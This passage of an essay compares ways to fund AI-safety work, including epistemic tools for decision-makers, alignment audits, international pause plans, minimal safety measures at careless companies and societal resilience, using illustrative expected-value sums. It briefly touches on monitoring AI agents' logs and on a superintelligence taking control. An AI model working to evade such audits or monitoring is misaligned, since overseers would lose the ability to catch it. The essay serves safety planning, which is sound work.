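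Agreement about the danger may also take too long. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. Science is slow partly because it admits only evidence that can persuade people with very different starting assumptions. If there isn't time to wait for consensus, tools that helped people judge weaker evidence sooner would be valuable. But Cotra also values science's strict rules, and has some sympathy for the argument that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Someone who accepts that argument should prefer experiments to forecasts, even though the experiments may finish too late.

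#### How hard alignment is

Suppose the chance of finding a method is 5% rather than 30%, and success needs all three factors. Raising the knowledge factor by 0.1 then adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, because well-informed people would usually have no method to use. Raising the chance of finding a method by the same 0.1 still adds 2.4 points.

The result is different if a pause can replace the method. A step in knowledge then gains 1.0 point and a step in the method gains 1.9, but the method costs three times as much, so knowledge gains more for the same money. Believing that alignment is extremely hard is therefore a reason to spend on methods only if a long pause is also very unlikely. MIRI's leaders believe that alignment is this hard and want a pause, so they have a strong reason to inform governments.

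Anthropic's alignment science blog describes a more hopeful approach. Developers would audit a model in many ways during training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If their attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment didn't seem tractable. This can work without a general solution to alignment, but only if the audits catch the misalignment. Anyone who finds the approach promising should therefore want better audits.

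Some people want AI to be wise as well as obedient. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors said that people should mostly hand the remaining hard problems to AI by the end of the scenario, but agreed that making AI good enough at philosophy for this may be very difficult and may not happen by default. This worry is a reason to favour the part of AI for epistemics that tries to improve AI systems' own reasoning.

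#### Whether the key people are mistaken or motivated

80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, overlooking consequences or missing a better compromise. If so, information and negotiation tools should help a lot.

AI Futures Project is less hopeful about the heads of the leading AI companies. Its best guess is that they understand the danger and continue anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as the lesser evil. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that these leaders' warnings about AI are sincere, since they gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. This gives some support to the guess that they understand the danger. If the warnings are sincere, the leaders are unlikely to learn much from another one.

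Experts outside the companies worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Politicians and voters are therefore the most likely to lack this knowledge, which is a reason to build tools for them first.

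Even a well-informed chief executive may be wrong about whether rivals would race. Correcting that belief takes evidence about the rivals' behaviour rather than another report on the danger of AI.

#### Whether the tools will arrive anyway

General AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, according to Alexander. A charity that funds a better forecaster may therefore give officials better forecasts only about six months before they could get them from a general model.

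80,000 Hours replies that a project can still be worthwhile after someone overtakes it, because the investment it attracts or the knowledge it produces may help later tools arrive sooner. This is possible, but donors have little chance of checking whether the original project caused any speedup. The risk of being overtaken mostly affects which tools to fund, since it counts against general forecasting tools much more than against tools that nobody can sell.

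#### Whether the people who matter would use them

The table's cost of 1 for a step in knowledge assumes that all the relevant people use the tool. If only half do, the gain per unit of cost falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which is lower than for either the method or power. Knowledge keeps the highest gain per unit of cost only if more than 75% use the tool.

Companies may also use a reasoning tool without acting on all of its findings. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, discusses how to get a company to promise a conditional pause. This may be no easier than persuading it to stop at once, because the promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others would do in response, and Irving thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence. If he is right, a tool that produced one clear test result would influence a company more than one that produced a subtle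 analysis of its rivals' intentions.

Doubts about whether institutions will use epistemic tools are a reason to spend more on getting the tools into existing routines. The jobs that 80,000 Hours lists include helping key institutions bring the tools into their decisions and teaching people there to use them. A funder who thinks those institutions will never adopt the tools should fund other work.

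### Plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has worked out plans for different levels of political will. He also co-wrote *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A, an international deal to slow AI down, and contrasts it with Plans B, C, D and S. These correspond to the main ways the United States might respond, or fail to respond, as superintelligence approaches.

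The best investment depends on which plan is possible. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, groups the plans into two broad kinds and lists what would help with each. A global pause needs public awareness, politicians who understand the problem, and technology for verification. If the race continues, it helps if companies that take alignment seriously are far ahead, have strong alignment teams, and are willing to use up their lead on safety research at the last moment. An epistemic tool for legislators would help mainly with a pause, while a test that the leading company could use to tell when its model was becoming too dangerous would help mainly in a race.

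*Ten people on the inside*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that draws on conversations with Greenblatt, considers a company with very little will to address misalignment. The company is in a hurry, and it talks about the risks of AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Only ten of its staff are really worried. They might get 3% of the company's computing power, and the company will drop any safety measure that makes other people's work harder. One critic thought that even 3% was ten times too high, and that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder.

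These ten people would benefit most from safety techniques that outsiders have already developed and that take little effort to adopt. A tool that reviewed the logs of the company's AI agents after the agents had finished might suit them, since it would interfere with few people's work. A briefing tool for ministers would not help them directly.

How much to spend on each situation depends on how likely it is. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company's summary, the forecast puts the chance of Plan A at 3% to 15% and the chance of Plan D, the most likely, at 25% to 50%. Suppose verification research would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, but only under Plan A, while cheap safety techniques would cut it by 2 points, but only under Plan D.

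| Chance of Plan A | Chance of Plan D | Value of verification research | Value of cheap techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 3% | 50% | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |

Different values within the authors' range can reverse the ranking. Larsen, one of those authors, acknowledges in a follow-up post, *Plan A* (2026), that many of his suggestions for further research are relevant only if the world has already slowed AI a great deal.

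Information can also change which plan is possible. If survival were 40 percentage points more likely under Plan A than under Plan D, evidence that made Plan A one point more likely and Plan D one point less likely would cut the risk by 0.4 points. This may be the best argument for epistemic tools when political will is low. *Ten people on the inside* also suggests gathering concrete evidence of risk to increase political will, but a reader pointed out that an irresponsible company might prevent the research or refuse to publish it.

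### Institutional change and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), think that AI companies and their strongest critics both pay too little attention to what happens after somebody builds a capable system. All three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

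Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They would then ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient, and how to reform the agencies that regulate them.

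They want many kinds of defence against AI risk, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience, roughly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected component. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and restricting access won't be enough.

In the three-factor example, resilience would help in the 92.8% of cases where something else had failed. A programme that let society recover from one in ten of those failures would gain 9.3 points, nearly four times as much as a step in the method. But resilience helps only with disasters that are survivable in principle. Backup systems and fast vaccine production would help against a cyberattack or an engineered virus, but would be little use against a superintelligence that had taken control. If only a tenth of the failures were survivable in principle, and the programme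 let society recover from one in ten of those, it would gain 0.9 points. Kapoor and colleagues therefore disagree with AI Futures Project about priorities partly because the two groups worry about different disasters.

If institutions set the pace, there is more time to build epistemic tools, but institutions will be slow to use them. Better advice would do little for an agency that takes five years to change a rule. A funder who holds this view might still want good evidence about which rule to change first.

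Kapoor and colleagues are also collecting evidence on the question of time. Their new organisation, STABL, plans regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, where success is hard to check. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents wrote. AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, so STABL's founders see a growing gap between the two kinds of work. If later tests showed the gap closing, the founders would have reason to expect faster change.

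### Specialised tools and mixed portfolios

STABL's tests are a specialised epistemic tool, built to answer one question that affects many plans. A general tool, such as an argument analyser, can help with any question, including many unrelated to AI risk. Suppose a general tool makes each of 50 decisions one percentage point more likely to be right, but only two of them matter for avoiding a catastrophe. A specialised tool that makes one of those two decisions five points more likely to be right does more for safety.

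Specialised tools depend on knowing in advance which decisions matter. A general adviser might notice a danger that nobody had thought to test for, so someone worried about hidden problems may prefer one. 80,000 Hours also likes tools that act directly on a particular threat, such as AI that detects dangerous pathogens. These tools can be useful even if decision-makers learn nothing from them.

Spreading money across several kinds of work protects against being wrong about the cruxes. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises Google's plan of April 2025 for depending on at least eight conditions, so that it fails if any one is false. Even if each condition had an independent 90% chance of being true, all eight would be true only 43% of the time. A plan that needed only one of three independent alternatives to work, each with a 50% chance, would succeed 88% of the time. Real alternatives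 are rarely so independent. For example, leaders who don't believe in the danger may ignore an alignment technique, a deception test and a proposal to pause, in which case better-informed leaders would help all three.

Some investments work against each other, which limits how much a portfolio can diversify. Alexander wants to keep preparing for the race in case a pause fails, and objects to campaigns that would give up this fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. Vitalik replies that the fallback amounts to the self-appointed good side speeding up AI before the bad side does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, but says people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Irving's proposal would avoid part of the conflict, because a company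 that paused alone would move its staff to alignment and products, then resume training if nobody followed.

Most epistemic tools fit either side's plan. A company that pauses conditionally needs to know what its rivals are doing, and so does one that is deciding when to use up its lead. The tools are therefore a fairly safe part of a portfolio, though a tool that fits every plan can still contribute very little to any of them.

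A small donor can sensibly give everything to one area, but the field as a whole can't, because its combined work can change which area is best. In the original example, two 0.1 steps would raise knowledge from 0.6 to 0.8. A step in power would then gain 2.4 points instead of 1.8, so at twice the cost it would be as good a purchase as another step in knowledge. Any fixed share, such as the 30% of people that Forethought suggested for its three categories of tools, would therefore need revising as the work progressed.
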